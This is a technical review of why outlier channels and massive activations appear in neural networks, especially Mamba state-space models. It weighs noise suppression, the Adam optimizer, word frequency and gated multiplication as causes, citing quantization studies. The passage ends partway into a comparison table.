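Networks that compute with features in superposition need to remove noise. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows that small errors can otherwise grow exponentially from layer to layer. Hänni and colleagues insert extra ReLU layers to reduce the interference before the next step of the computation. The network in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) also uses ReLUs to remove noise below a set size. Hänni and colleagues use no normalization layers, so noise removal does not require outliers.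 They cite GPT-2 as weak evidence that real models correct errors, since small changes to its activations barely affect its output.

Thresholds can separate signal from interference only if the two differ in size. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, study a related problem in the weights that connect features. Superposition adds noise to these weights too, and the noisy weights can be as large as the real ones. If activations behave the same way, no amount of uniform shrinking would separate signal from interference.

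### Rescaling for other purposes

A large component that shrinks the rest of the vector could serve purposes unrelated to interference. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-documented case. It studies "entropy neurons" in the last layer of GPT-2 and other models with up to 7 billion parameters. These neurons write large values in directions that the output matrix maps almost to zero. The values lengthen the vector, so the final normalization shrinks everything else. This moves the scores of all candidate tokens closer together, which makes the model less confident without changing its ranking of them much.

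To test this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the model's loss changed, then repeated the test with the normalization divisor held fixed. Fixing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that the same neurons persist in versions of GPT-2 without LayerNorm, where they can no longer affect confidence through the divisor.

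A convolutional image generator offers another example. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019) traces blob-shaped flaws in the generator's images to a normalization step. It proposes that a strong local spike dominates the statistics used for normalization, which lets the generator control the strength of the signal elsewhere. Removing that step eliminated the blobs. This normalization works across the positions of each feature map (the grid of values for one channel), so it differs from RMSNorm, but the spike has the same role as an outlier.

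Normalization can also help a network discard old information. *Residual Stream Norms Grow Exponentially over the Forward Pass* (2023), an Alignment Forum post, reports that the residual vector in GPT2-XL grows by about 4.5% per layer. At that rate, a feature written at layer 5 and left alone has a fifth of its original relative size by layer 41. The post's favored explanation is that a layer cannot easily cancel an old feature, because it receives only normalized values, but can overshadow it by writing larger new ones. Unlike a single outlier, this growth changes the ratio between old and new features, so it could suppress old information without a threshold.

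Qiu, Huang and colleagues argue more generally that outliers rescale the other channels and help keep training stable. They leave open why training needs this rescaling. Noise suppression is one possible explanation, but their evidence for rescaling does not favor it over other explanations.

### What the hypothesis predicts

The noise-suppression hypothesis leads to three predictions:

1. Outliers should occur wherever features are in superposition and a normalization layer rescales whole vectors, with or without attention.
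2. They should be absent where no such normalization exists, because a large value in one channel then cannot shrink the others.
3. They should be larger, relative to the other channels, when more features are active at once or when the network packs more features into each channel.

The table compares these predictions with those of the alternatives.

| | Noise suppression through normalization | Rescaling for another purpose | Dettmers's mechanism |
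|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers without attention | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outliers without vector-wide normalization | No | No | Yes |
| Larger outliers with more interference | Yes | No particular reason | Possibly |

The first prediction covers most modern networks, since superposition is probably common. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) points out that ResNet-18, a convolutional image classifier, distinguishes 1,000 classes using 512 channels, and that Llama 3 8B has 4,096 channels for a vocabulary of more than 128,000 tokens. Mamba's vocabulary is also far larger than its width, and its blocks use normalization too, so outliers in its residual stream would fit the hypothesis.

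However, Mamba's activation function, SiLU, makes the prediction less certain because it has no sharp cutoff. It multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1 that rises smoothly with the input. If SiLU replaces ReLU in the threshold example, the outputs are 1.23 for the signal and 0.17 for the interference. After halving the inputs, they are 0.31 and −0.05. The signal is about seven times as large as the interference in magnitude both times, so the scaling doesn't help. Large weights before SiLU would sharpen its cutoff and restore the benefit. Mamba's output gate can also reduce a noisy channel directly, which makes an outlier less useful.

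If the second prediction failed, that would count against every explanation that relies on normalization. Qiu, Huang and colleagues found that outliers did become much smaller when they replaced RMSNorm with a function that acts on each channel separately. But this result doesn't show what the rescaling is for, because any purpose would lead to the same prediction.

Only the third prediction distinguishes noise suppression from rescaling for some other purpose, and no published experiment appears to have tested it directly. It could be tested within one model by checking whether outliers are larger on tokens where more features are active, or across models by varying how many features each one packs into its channels.

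Both tests require measuring superposition, but *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) explains that an exact measure requires knowing the true features, which researchers do not know for real models. The paper therefore uses a toy model that compresses 100 known features into 20 hidden units, and the researchers control superposition by changing how often each feature is zero. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) estimates the number of features a toy model represents from the lengths of their vectors and compares it with the width. Neither toy model has a normalization layer, so they cannot show the proposed effect. Adding RMSNorm between the compressed vector and the readout would allow a direct test.

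Comparing raw outlier sizes across models of different widths could also be misleading. Going from 1,024 to 4,096 channels halves the typical overlap between features, but doubles the outlier needed to scale the other channels by 0.71, from 32 to 64. Outliers could therefore grow with width even as interference falls. A fairer measure is a²/d, where a is the outlier's size relative to the typical size of the other channels and d is the number of channels.

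Liu and colleagues found that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduces superposition in their toy model. Qiu, Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which stronger weight decay reduced outliers in language models. The two results fit the third prediction, but weight decay also directly discourages the large weights that can produce outliers. A convincing test would have to change the number of active features while keeping the training method and width the same.

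## Other causes that would produce outliers in any architecture

If a Mamba model has outlier channels, noise suppression is only one possible cause. At least four others don't depend on softmax attention: the Adam optimizer, normalization layers combined with certain training settings, the uneven frequency of words, and the multiplication of one activation by another. All four have more direct experimental support than noise suppression, though nearly all of that support comes from transformers.

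### The Adam optimizer

An optimizer adjusts a network's weights during training. The simplest one, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how strongly the weight affects the loss. Most language models use Adam or a close variant. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square. It then changes the weight by

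−learning rate × m ÷ (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant, usually 10⁻⁸. Because of the division by √v, weights with small gradients move about as far as weights with large ones.

This makes Adam's update depend on the choice of axes. Suppose two weights have gradients of 1 and 0.01. SGD changes the first weight 100 times as much as the second, while Adam's first step changes both equally. Along axes rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient has components of 0.71 and 0.70. Adam takes equal steps along those axes, which add up to a change in the first weight alone. Its update is therefore different after the rotation, while SGD's is the same. Adam can therefore single out individual channels even if the architecture treats all directions alike.

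Elhage and colleagues came to suspect Adam of causing outliers by ruling out other explanations. In their 200-million-parameter transformer, a typical layer had 20 to 60 channels, out of 1,280, with values above 6. After ruling out LayerNorm, they considered rounding errors, which might favor keeping large and small numbers in separate channels. They rotated the weight matrices of a trained model, which mixed all the channels, and its loss hardly changed. They then trained two models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. Both performed as well as the ordinary model and had a residual-stream kurtosis of almost exactly 3. The heavy tails reappeared in the axes the layers used when all layers shared one rotation, but nearly vanished when each layer had its own. Adam was the most likely remaining cause, though they did not consider this proved.

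*S2D* (2026) cites a direct test in which the same 12-million-parameter transformer was trained on short children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with SGD, although SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

*From Attention to Activation* compares more optimizers on a 130-million-parameter GPT-2. One of them, OrthoAdam, rotates the gradients with fixed random matrices, applies Adam's formula, and rotates the result back, so Adam's scaling is no longer applied along the model's own axes.

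| Optimizer | Kurtosis | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140 | 432 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp (scales like Adam, without averaging the gradient) | 70.5 | 302 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum, trained 8 times longer | 5.0 | 17.8 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum, trained 8 times longer | 3.2 | 13.1 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 43.5 | 26.8 |

All five models used softmax-1 and an RMSNorm with a single weight for all channels. Restoring the ordinary softmax raised the kurtosis with OrthoAdam to 323, and restoring the per-channel weights instead raised it to 381. Changing the optimizer was therefore not enough by itself to keep kurtosis low.

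For a longer training run, the same paper reports the first token separately from the rest, which helps distinguish massive activations from outlier channels. The figures are average kurtosis in a GPT-2 of the same size.

| Attention and optimizer | First token | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, Adam | 515 | 142 |
| Softmax-1, Adam | 175 | 144 |
| Softmax, OrthoAdam | 446 | 20 |
| Softmax-1, OrthoAdam | 10 | 7 |

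Changing the softmax mainly affected the first token, while changing the optimizer mainly affected the others. This is consistent with softmax attention driving massive activations and Adam driving outlier channels. In a Llama-style model of the same size, however, OrthoAdam alone changed neither figure, and only both changes together removed the outliers.

These experiments explain why large values line up with single channels, but they don't show that Adam creates the large values. Kurtosis cannot detect a large component spread over many channels, even though such a component would change RMSNorm's divisor as much as one of the same size in a single channel. Noise suppression could therefore produce the large component, and Adam could align it with a channel.

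### Normalization and training settings

He et al. trained transformers with different normalization layers and found outliers with all of them. Peak kurtosis was more than 10,000 times its initial value, and it was highest in the version with no trainable normalization weights.

The Outlier Protected block removes the transformer's normalization layers. To keep training stable, it scales down each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream and normalizes the queries and keys inside attention. At 1.2 billion parameters, a model built from these blocks matched the ordinary transformer's perplexity of 13.9, while its kurtosis never rose much above 20 and was sometimes 10,000 times lower than the ordinary model's. At 7 billion parameters, kurtosis exceeded 600 in the ordinary model and stayed below 10 in the modified one.

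Noise suppression also predicts fewer outliers without normalization, but He and colleagues suggest a different reason. They link outliers to poor signal propagation, meaning that the vectors of different tokens become too similar as they pass through the network. An identity they derive implies a ceiling on their version of kurtosis. For token vectors of equal length and a large sample of tokens,

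kurtosis ≤ number of channels × average squared similarity between tokens

Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 1 when they point the same way. In a layer with 2,000 channels, a similarity of 0.1 between all tokens limits kurtosis to 20, and a similarity of 0.8 limits it to 1,280. Similar tokens allow outliers but don't guarantee them, because the channels can become correlated with each other instead. In practice, similarity and kurtosis rose together, and the layer whose kurtosis peaked above 1,000 also had the most similar tokens, with an average similarity that peaked above 0.8.

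Training settings also affect outliers. A lower learning rate reduced them, and so did a larger ε in Adam, which weakens the optimizer's scaling for weights with small gradients. He et al. also tried SOAP, an optimizer that applies Adam's formula in rotated axes and updates those axes during training. In a 125-million-parameter OPT model with normalization layers, SOAP cut average kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1. Combining SOAP with the Outlier Protected block lowered it to 1.2, close to the minimum of 1.

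One of their experiments used a plain feed-forward image classifier, which has no attention. SGD again produced fewer outliers than Adam, although the network trained at a similar speed with both. This is some evidence that the optimizer effect extends beyond transformers.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, tested a combination of such changes at 1.4 billion parameters. They replaced Adam with Muon, an optimizer that transforms each gradient matrix as a whole and doesn't scale each weight separately. After 100 billion tokens, excess kurtosis was 1,819 with Adam and 361 with Muon for all weights. It was 1,575 when they used Muon but kept Adam for the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output. In that last setup, it fell to 0.04 when they also used a normalization layer with a single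 weight and added a learned matrix next to the embeddings to spread large values over many channels.

Adam is not the only cause of outliers, since no part of the model with the figure of 361 used it. The model with all the changes stayed free of outliers through a trillion tokens but still had attention sinks. *S2D* concludes from the earlier work that the extreme sizes are mostly artifacts of optimization. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025), a paper on training in 8-bit arithmetic, instead emphasizes poor signal propagation as the root cause. The two views are compatible, because normalization could create the conditions for outliers and Adam could determine where they form.

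### Word frequency

A few words make up much of any text, so a language model can predict better than chance by always giving words such as "the" a high score. It can do this with a channel that holds a large, steady value. To score a candidate token, the model multiplies each channel's final value by the token's output weight for that channel, then adds the results. If a channel always holds 50 and its weight for "the" is 0.1, it adds 5 to the score of "the" in every context.

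*Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect in the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. It counted a channel as an outlier if its median magnitude over 50,000 texts fell in the top 1% of all values. Each model had 4 to 38 such channels.

Pythia-12B had 36 outlier channels out of 5,120. Setting them to zero lowered its next-token accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3% and raised the number of different tokens it predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. When Macocco and colleagues kept only these 36 channels, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 texts. The channels favored "the" by about the same amount even when the full model correctly chose a rarer word such as "States", but in those cases the other channels outweighed them.

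Five of the eight models followed this pattern. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, removing the outlier channels hardly affected accuracy, so those channels must have another role or none. Most of the last-layer outliers were also absent from earlier layers. Word frequency may therefore explain outliers near the output but not others.

Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, found a related pattern in BERT and RoBERTa. Values in the outlier channels correlated with how often the input token occurred in the training data, far more than values in random channels did. But disabling the outliers made BERT predict common tokens more often, the opposite of the effect in Pythia. BERT fills in missing words using the text on both sides, while Pythia predicts the next token from the text before it. Macocco and colleagues suggest that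 this difference, along with the different criteria for outliers, may explain the opposite results.

Puccetti and colleagues found no outliers in transformers trained on proteins or audio, whose vocabularies have only 30 to 40 tokens. They did find two outlier channels in a vision transformer, which has no vocabulary, so uneven word frequencies cannot have produced them. Disabling both channels lowered the model's accuracy on a 100-class image task from 92.5% to 84.9%.

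This explanation should apply to any network that predicts words, because it concerns the output layer and not how tokens exchange information. A model with a separate learned bias for each word would need such a channel less, since the bias could raise the scores of common words directly.

### Multiplying two activations

A gate can turn two moderate activations into an extreme one by multiplying them. If both grow tenfold, from 3 to 30, their product grows a hundredfold, from 9 to 900. The output of an ordinary unit such as ReLU would grow only tenfold for the same increase in its input.

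The feed-forward blocks of most recent transformers use a gated unit called SwiGLU. For an input vector x and two learned weight vectors w₁ and w₂, it computes

(w₁ · x) × SiLU(w₂ · x)

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged, so the output grows roughly with the square of the input's length when w₁·x and w₂·x are both large. This happens most easily if w₁ and w₂ point in the same direction. For unit weight vectors and an input of length 30, the product can reach 900 if the weights are parallel. If they are at right angles, the largest product comes from an input midway between them and is 21.2 × 21.2, or about 450.

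*Scaling FP8 training to trillion-token LLMs* (Fishman, Chmiel and colleagues, 2024) proved that, with weight decay, the two vectors become parallel or opposite if training converges and the inputs to SiLU are large enough. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, strong outliers emerged only after about 200 billion tokens of training, and training in 8-bit arithmetic broke down soon afterwards.

Sun and colleagues found a similar mechanism behind the massive activations of Llama 2 7B. In the early block that creates them, each affected channel receives roughly

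λ × (s · x)²

where s is a fixed direction, nearly the same for all affected channels, and λ is a large number specific to the channel. A token whose normalized vector lines up with s produces extreme values in all of these channels at once, while other tokens produce little.

*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an unusually large value in a single channel can trigger massive activations. The researchers fed random vectors into the feed-forward layer that creates these activations. Moving the largest value to channel 894 produced massive activations at the output, but moving it to channel 0 or channel 1,742 did not.

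Gates are not necessary for large values in the residual stream. *Mitigating Quantization Errors Due to Activation Spikes in GLU-Based LLMs* (2024) reports them in models with and without gated feed-forward layers, although only the gated models had sharp spikes in the inputs to specific layers. *PowLU* (2026) replaces SwiGLU with a function that limits the squaring, and reports fewer outliers and competitive performance.

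A gated feed-forward layer doesn't guarantee massive activations either. Sun and colleagues found that a gate on the attention output mostly removes them, even though the feed-forward layers can still amplify activations. The multiplication in a gated feed-forward layer explains how a network can produce an extreme value, but not why training leads it to do so.

Mamba's output gate also multiplies two values computed from the same normalized vector, though one of them first passes through the convolution and the state update. If both values grow by the same factor, their product grows by the square of that factor. A Mamba block could therefore turn moderate inputs into an extreme value at a particular token without any softmax.

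A gate can also require extreme inputs. In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied a linear-attention model whose gate controls how much of the old state is kept. The gate's output, like a softmax weight, can approach zero but never reach it, so erasing almost all of the old state takes an input of around −120. These large values occur inside the block and need not reach the residual stream.

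### What each explanation predicts

The table compares these explanations with the two from earlier sections. "Channels" means outlier channels, and "massive" means massive activations at particular tokens. An LSTM is a recurrent network with gates between 0 and 1 and outputs between −1 and 1. The column for convolutional networks assumes an image classifier with batch normalization, which rescales each channel separately using statistics from many images.

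| Explanation | Pure SSM | Linear attention | Hybrid | LSTM | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | No massive | No massive | Massive, tied to the softmax layers | No massive | No massive |
| Noise suppression | Channels | Channels | Channels | Neither, unless it normalizes whole vectors | Neither, unless it normalizes whole vectors |
| Adam | Channels | Channels | Channels | Channels, but small in absolute size | Channels if trained with Adam, few with SGD |
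| Normalization and training settings | Channels | Channels | Channels | Fewer channels | Unclear |
| Word frequency | Channels near the output | Channels near the output | Channels near the output | Channels near the output, if it predicts words | Neither, if classes are about equally common |
| Multiplied activations | Massive, mainly inside blocks | Massive, if the model has gates | Massive, mainly from gated layers | Neither in the outputs | Neither, unless it has gates |

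The entry for softmax attention in hybrids fits Su and colleagues' observation of massive activations at sink tokens just before the softmax layers. The other entries are inferred from each mechanism, and most are not a firm yes or no.

In the first three columns, every explanation except softmax attention and multiplied activations predicts outlier channels, so finding such channels in Mamba cannot show which of these explanations is right. LSTMs and convolutional networks separate the explanations better, but they differ from transformers in many other ways.

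### How much a measurement should change the odds

A small calculation shows how much a result from Mamba can help us choose between three explanations of outlier channels: they all come from softmax attention, they suppress noise, or Adam produces them. The first is a broader claim than the do-nothing argument, which covers only massive activations. All the probabilities are invented, and the calculation assumes that exactly one explanation is true, although several causes may combine.

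To apply Bayes' rule, we multiply each explanation's starting probability by the probability of the observed result if that explanation were true, then rescale the products to sum to 100%.

| | Softmax attention only | Noise suppression | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of finding outlier channels in a large, well-trained Mamba | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Probability after finding them | 10% | 36% | 54% |
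| Probability after finding none | 90% | 4% | 6% |
| Chance of finding them in a small, briefly trained Mamba | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| Probability after finding none there | 60% | 16% | 24% |

The product for softmax attention is 50% × 10% = 5%. The other two are 18% and 27%, and the three sum to 50%, so doubling each gives the third row. Finding outlier channels lowers the probability of the attention-only explanation from 50% to 10%. The probability of noise suppression rises from 20% to 36%, but only because the attention-only explanation became less likely. The ratio of noise suppression to Adam stays at 2 to 3, because the result was equally likely under both explanations.

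One way to separate these two explanations is to train a Mamba model with SGD or OrthoAdam. If Adam is responsible, the outlier channels should disappear. If noise suppression is responsible, a large component should remain, but it may be spread over many channels, so researchers would also have to look for large values along directions other than the channel axes.

Finding no outliers can be as informative as finding them, but only if the study would probably have found them had the mechanism been operating. In the table, finding none in the large model raises the probability of the attention-only explanation to 90%, compared with only 60% for the small model.

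Training time is one reason for the difference. In Fishman and colleagues' model, strong outliers took about 200 billion tokens to emerge. In a BERT model that Puccetti and colleagues examined, disabling the outliers clearly damaged the model only after 80,000 training steps. In Pythia-12B, the number of last-layer outlier channels rose from 7 at step 2,000 to 38 at step 4,000. Dong and colleagues saw large values move between channels early in training and settle in fixed ones later, so measuring an early checkpoint could miss a lasting outlier channel.

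Outliers also grow with model size. In the GPT-2 models from *From Attention to Activation*, as size increased from 60 million to 1.4 billion parameters, average kurtosis outside the first token rose from 78 to 352 and the largest activation from 267 to 7,051.

But even the 12-million-parameter transformer trained on children's stories developed outliers, in less than 15 minutes on one processor. The best control is a transformer of the same size, trained on the same data with the same optimizer. If the transformer develops outlier channels and the Mamba model does not, short training or small size alone cannot explain the difference.

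## Outlier channels in Mamba models reported by quantization research

Mamba language models have outlier channels even though they have no softmax attention. Quantization researchers found these outliers at each block's input from the residual stream, mostly in the same channels from layer to layer, as in transformers. They also found much larger values inside the block, after the state update and the output gate. Those values probably have a different cause, because that part of the block multiplies several activations together.

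### The first report

Pierro and Abreu ran Mamba models on Wikipedia text and applied the six-standard-deviation rule to the inputs of the four projections. They then set the outlier channels to zero, one projection type at a time, and tested the model on six language tasks. The table gives their results for the 130-million-parameter model. One of the tasks, LAMBADA, is to predict the last word of a passage.

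| Where they zeroed the outliers | Outlier channels there | LAMBADA | Average of six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | – | 44.3% | 52.6% |
| "in" | Under 1%, mostly the same across layers | 0% | 39.4% |
| "x" | Under 1%, no regular pattern across layers | 26.9% | 46.7% |
| "dt" (step size) | Almost none | 44.3% | 51.9% |
| "out" | Under 1%, no regular pattern across layers | 32.5% | 50.8% |
| All four | – | 0% | 40.0% |

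Random guessing would average about 37.5% on these tasks, so zeroing the outliers at "in" removed nearly all of the model's ability to do them. This model has 768 channels there, so the outliers, at under 1% of channels, number at most seven per layer. Zeroing the outliers at the other projections as well did not lower accuracy further. The total drop was 12.61 percentage points in this model and 17.49 points, from 68.46% to 50.97%, in the model with 2.8 billion parameters.

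Pierro and Abreu did not repeat the test with randomly chosen channels, as Kovaleva and colleagues and Dettmers and colleagues had done for transformers. The "out" row is a partial substitute. The same rule also selected under 1% of the channels there, and zeroing them lowered the score by only 1.8 points, so removing a few channels doesn't always ruin the model. But the outliers at "in" are in mostly the same channels from block to block, so zeroing them hides those channels from nearly every block. A fair control would hide the same number of ordinary channels from every block.

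The intervention zeroes the outliers at the projection's input, after normalization, when they have already made the other channels smaller. This leaves the other channels unchanged, so the damage cannot come from a loss of rescaling. If the outlier channels served only to suppress noise by shrinking the others, zeroing them at this point would do little. The result therefore suggests that the blocks also use the values in these channels directly, although the missing control makes this less certain.

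The experiment doesn't show whether the blocks use these values as information about the text or as constants. Sun and colleagues distinguished these possibilities for massive activations in LLaMA2-7B by replacing the values with their averages, but Pierro and Abreu tested only zero as a replacement.

### Large values after the state update

In *Quamba*, Chiang, Chang and colleagues (2024) found large outliers in the output of Mamba's state update (called the selective scan in quantization papers). They ran the same text through Mamba 2.8B and Llama 3.2 3B, a transformer of similar size, and plotted activations from the last layer of each. The scan output had large outliers, while Llama's attention output was smooth. Llama's outliers appeared in its feed-forward block.

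Simple arithmetic can account for much of this contrast. An attention head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, and an average cannot exceed the largest value that goes into it. The scan has no such limit. If we ignore earlier tokens and the direct path D, the current token's contribution to one channel after the output gate is

(C · B) × Δ × x × gate

where C · B is a sum over the entries of the hidden state. All of these factors depend on the block's input, so they can grow together. The table assumes one state entry and a step size Δ of 1.

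| Size of B, C, x and the gate | State (B × x) | Scan output (C × B × x) | After the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 25 | 125 | 625 |

*Q-Mamba* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) plots the inputs to two projections in the last layer of a Mamba model. The scale reaches about 25 for the "in" projection and about 600 for the "out" projection, which comes right after the gate. Mamba adds up contributions from 16 state entries per channel, so if each contribution were the product of four factors of about 2.5, the total would be about 600.

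Llama's feed-forward block also multiplies two activations, and its outliers appear right after that multiplication, just before a matrix maps the result back to the residual stream. Mamba's large values also come from a product just before such a matrix, so the scan output is easier to compare with the feed-forward block than with attention.

The formula may also explain why some outliers occur in particular channels and others at particular tokens. All channels share B and C, so a large B or C at one token raises that token's output in every channel. The input x and the gate differ between channels, so they can produce an outlier in just one. No study appears to have measured how much each factor contributes.

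*MambaQuant* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) found outliers in similar places. In Vim, a Mamba model for images, the inputs of the "out" projection varied greatly between channels. In Mamba language models, the weights that produce the gate also contained outliers. *LightMamba* (2025) reports many outliers in both the projections and the scan, and describes those at the "out" projection as scattered across different channels. This agrees with the irregular pattern Pierro and Abreu saw there.

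Xu and colleagues argue that the scan amplifies outliers because it multiplies by the same matrix again and again, which enlarges high channels and diminishes low ones. This needs a qualification. The factor that carries the old state forward, exp(ΔA), lies between 0 and 1, so repeated multiplication by it can only shrink a value. Channels can still drift apart because they accumulate new input at different rates. With a constant input, the state settles at

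h = ΔBx ÷ (1 − exp(ΔA))

If B and x are 1 and Δ is 0.1, the state settles at 1.05 for A = −1 and at 0.13 for A = −16. The scan can therefore make channels with identical input differ eightfold, but this is far too small to explain values in the hundreds unless B, C, x or the gate is also large.

Chiang and colleagues found that the values of the scan's input x, unlike those of its output, stayed at or below about 10, with at most 0.1% outliers. The model was still very sensitive to rounding errors in x, probably because B, C and Δ are all computed from it. They therefore clipped the largest values, about one in 100,000, so that they could round the rest more finely.

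The researchers applied a Hadamard transform to the scan output, which replaces each channel with a scaled combination of all channels, each either added or subtracted. Four channels with values of 8, 0, 0 and 0 become 4, 4, 4 and 4, so no single large value makes the rounding step larger. With both clipping and the transform, the 8-bit version of Mamba 2.8B averaged 62.2% on six tasks, compared with 63.1% at full precision, so the few clipped values cannot matter much to the model. *FastMamba* (2025), a design for running Mamba-2 on reprogrammable chips, uses the same transform.

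In *Quamba-SE*, Chen and Hemani (2026) stored the outliers in x coarsely instead of clipping them, and the average accuracy of Mamba-130M rose by 0.22 to 0.83 points. Their method also stores very small values more precisely, so the gain may not come from keeping the outliers.

### Mamba-2 and its hidden state

Mamba-2 adds a normalization layer just before the "out" projection. Chen and colleagues credit this layer with reducing the outliers there, and their plots show a scale of about 400 for Mamba-2 against 600 for the original Mamba. Normalizing a vector of 2,048 channels cannot by itself produce a value above √2,048, or about 45, so either the layer's learned weights enlarge some channels about ninefold or the plot shows the values before normalization.

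Chen and colleagues focused mainly on the hidden state, which has 128 entries per channel in Mamba-2. They plotted the state of a model with 370 million parameters as a grid, with one column for each channel and one row for each state entry. Some columns had large values throughout, and so did some rows. They call these rows "outlier states".

They explain the pattern by how Mamba-2 writes to its state. Each token adds the outer product of B and x, which is a table of every entry of B multiplied by every entry of x. Suppose B is (1, 20, 1) and x is (1, 30, 1):

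| | x = 1 | x = 30 | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B = 1 | 1 | 30 | 1 |
| B = 20 | 20 | 600 | 20 |
| B = 1 | 1 | 30 | 1 |

One large entry in x makes a whole column of the state large, and one in B makes a whole row large. The entry where they cross is 600, although neither factor exceeds 30.

This pattern is hard to quantize. Symmetric 4-bit integers run from −7 to 7, so a single step size for the whole table would be 600/7, or about 86, and everything except the 600 would round to zero. A separate step for each column still rounds the 30s in the 600's column to zero, and a separate step for each row does the same to the 20s in its row. But dividing each row by its entry in B and each column by its entry in x makes every cell 1.

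Chen and colleagues' method approximates this by giving each cell a step size that is the product of a row scale and a column scale. With 4-bit states, perplexity was 25.7, compared with 14.2 at full precision. It was 948 with a separate step for each row, 3,365 with a separate step for each column, and 4,816 with a single step. The gap supports the outer-product explanation, since two sets of scales work well only if the state is roughly a product of a row pattern and a column pattern.

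They also prove a version of the claim for a state built up over many tokens. If W_x and W_B are the weights that compute x and B from the block's input, then

variance of the state at channel i and entry j ∝ ‖row i of W_x‖² × ‖row j of W_B‖²

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. Under this formula, outlier channels and outlier states come from unusually large weights. The proof assumes that the inputs are normally distributed and equally variable, that the state decays at a constant rate, and that one further term is small. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the first two assumptions are strict. Their own plots show outliers in the block's input, which conflicts with the first. An outlier channel in the input would feed into both x and B, so the state could grow with the square of its size.

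Large entries in B and x combine through the outer product, which involves neither softmax nor superposition. This does not explain why training makes those entries large.

In the same paper, Mamba-2 2.7B performed much worse on texts of 4,000 tokens than on shorter ones, but a quantized version stayed stable even at 8,000. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study, *Stuffed Mamba*, which attributes such failures to a few outlier channels that grow until normalization makes the other channels vanish. They suspect that quantization limits this growth. If so, outliers in Mamba-2 shrink the other channels, as the noise-suppression explanation requires, but here the effect is harmful.

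*SSDi8* (Kim, Ko and colleagues, 2026) found that in larger Mamba-2 models, the typical size of activations varied by up to a factor of five between heads, the groups into which Mamba-2 divides its channels. Quamba2, the successor to Quamba, already used separate step sizes for groups of values. In Kim and colleagues' tests of 8-bit versions of Mamba-2 1.3B, Quamba2 averaged 58.3% on six tasks, compared with 55.2% for the original Quamba and 59.5% for the full-precision model. Part of the difficulty therefore seems to come from differences between whole groups of channels rather than from a few extreme channels.

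### Vision models

Vision Mamba models process an image's patches as a sequence of tokens. Studies of these models seem to conflict on whether outliers stay in the same channels.

In *PTQ4VM*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2024) plotted the input of an "out" projection in the smallest Vim model for three categories of images and found outliers in the same few channels each time. They report the same pattern in all the vision Mamba designs they studied. About 98% of activations lay in a narrow range, but in the Vim series the rest reached beyond 10,000.

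Ramachandran, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *OuroMamba*, found that outlier channels differ between tokens. They compared the first token of an image with the token at step 130 in one layer of Vim and saw clearly different outlier channels. They contrasted this with vision transformers, where earlier studies found outliers in fixed channels.

The two papers can both be right because they measured different tensors. Cho and colleagues measured the input of a projection. Ramachandran and colleagues measured exp(ΔA), which controls how much of the old state the scan keeps, and ΔB, which controls how much input it adds. Both factors contain the step size Δ, which changes from token to token, so the outlier channel may change with the content.

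The keep factor, exp(ΔA), cannot exceed 1. An outlier in this tensor is therefore large only relative to other keep factors and has little in common with an outlier channel in a transformer. Ramachandran and colleagues also observed that step sizes tend to be larger in informative parts of an image, such as the foreground, so the movement may simply be the gate's normal response to its input.

*QMamba* (2025) also found that the range of the hidden state in Vim changes from step to step, and uses different rounding intervals for different groups of steps. When Cho and colleagues quantized only the hidden state of the smallest Vim to 8 bits, the model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, fell from 76.1% to 6.8%. Quantizing only the projections lowered it to 57.8%.

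Some patterns depend on a token's position. Cho and colleagues found that particular positions, such as position 97, had similar activations regardless of the image. *Hardware-Friendly Token-Group Activation Quantization for Low-Bit Mamba Super-Resolution* (2026) studied a model that sharpens low-resolution images. It divided activations by their median magnitude and compared them before and after the scan in 20 blocks. The values were more widely spread after the scan because whole groups of tokens had larger activations than others, which the paper distinguishes from isolated outliers. We would expect the same pattern if B or C were larger at some tokens, since all channels share B and C.

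### Which findings match transformer outliers

In transformers, outlier channels occur mainly in the residual stream. *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization* (2024) confirmed this in two 7-billion-parameter models, Pythia and OLMo, where outliers developed mostly in the stream between blocks rather than between the layers inside a block. The table groups the Mamba findings by location in the model.

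| Place | Findings | Similarity to outlier channels in transformers |
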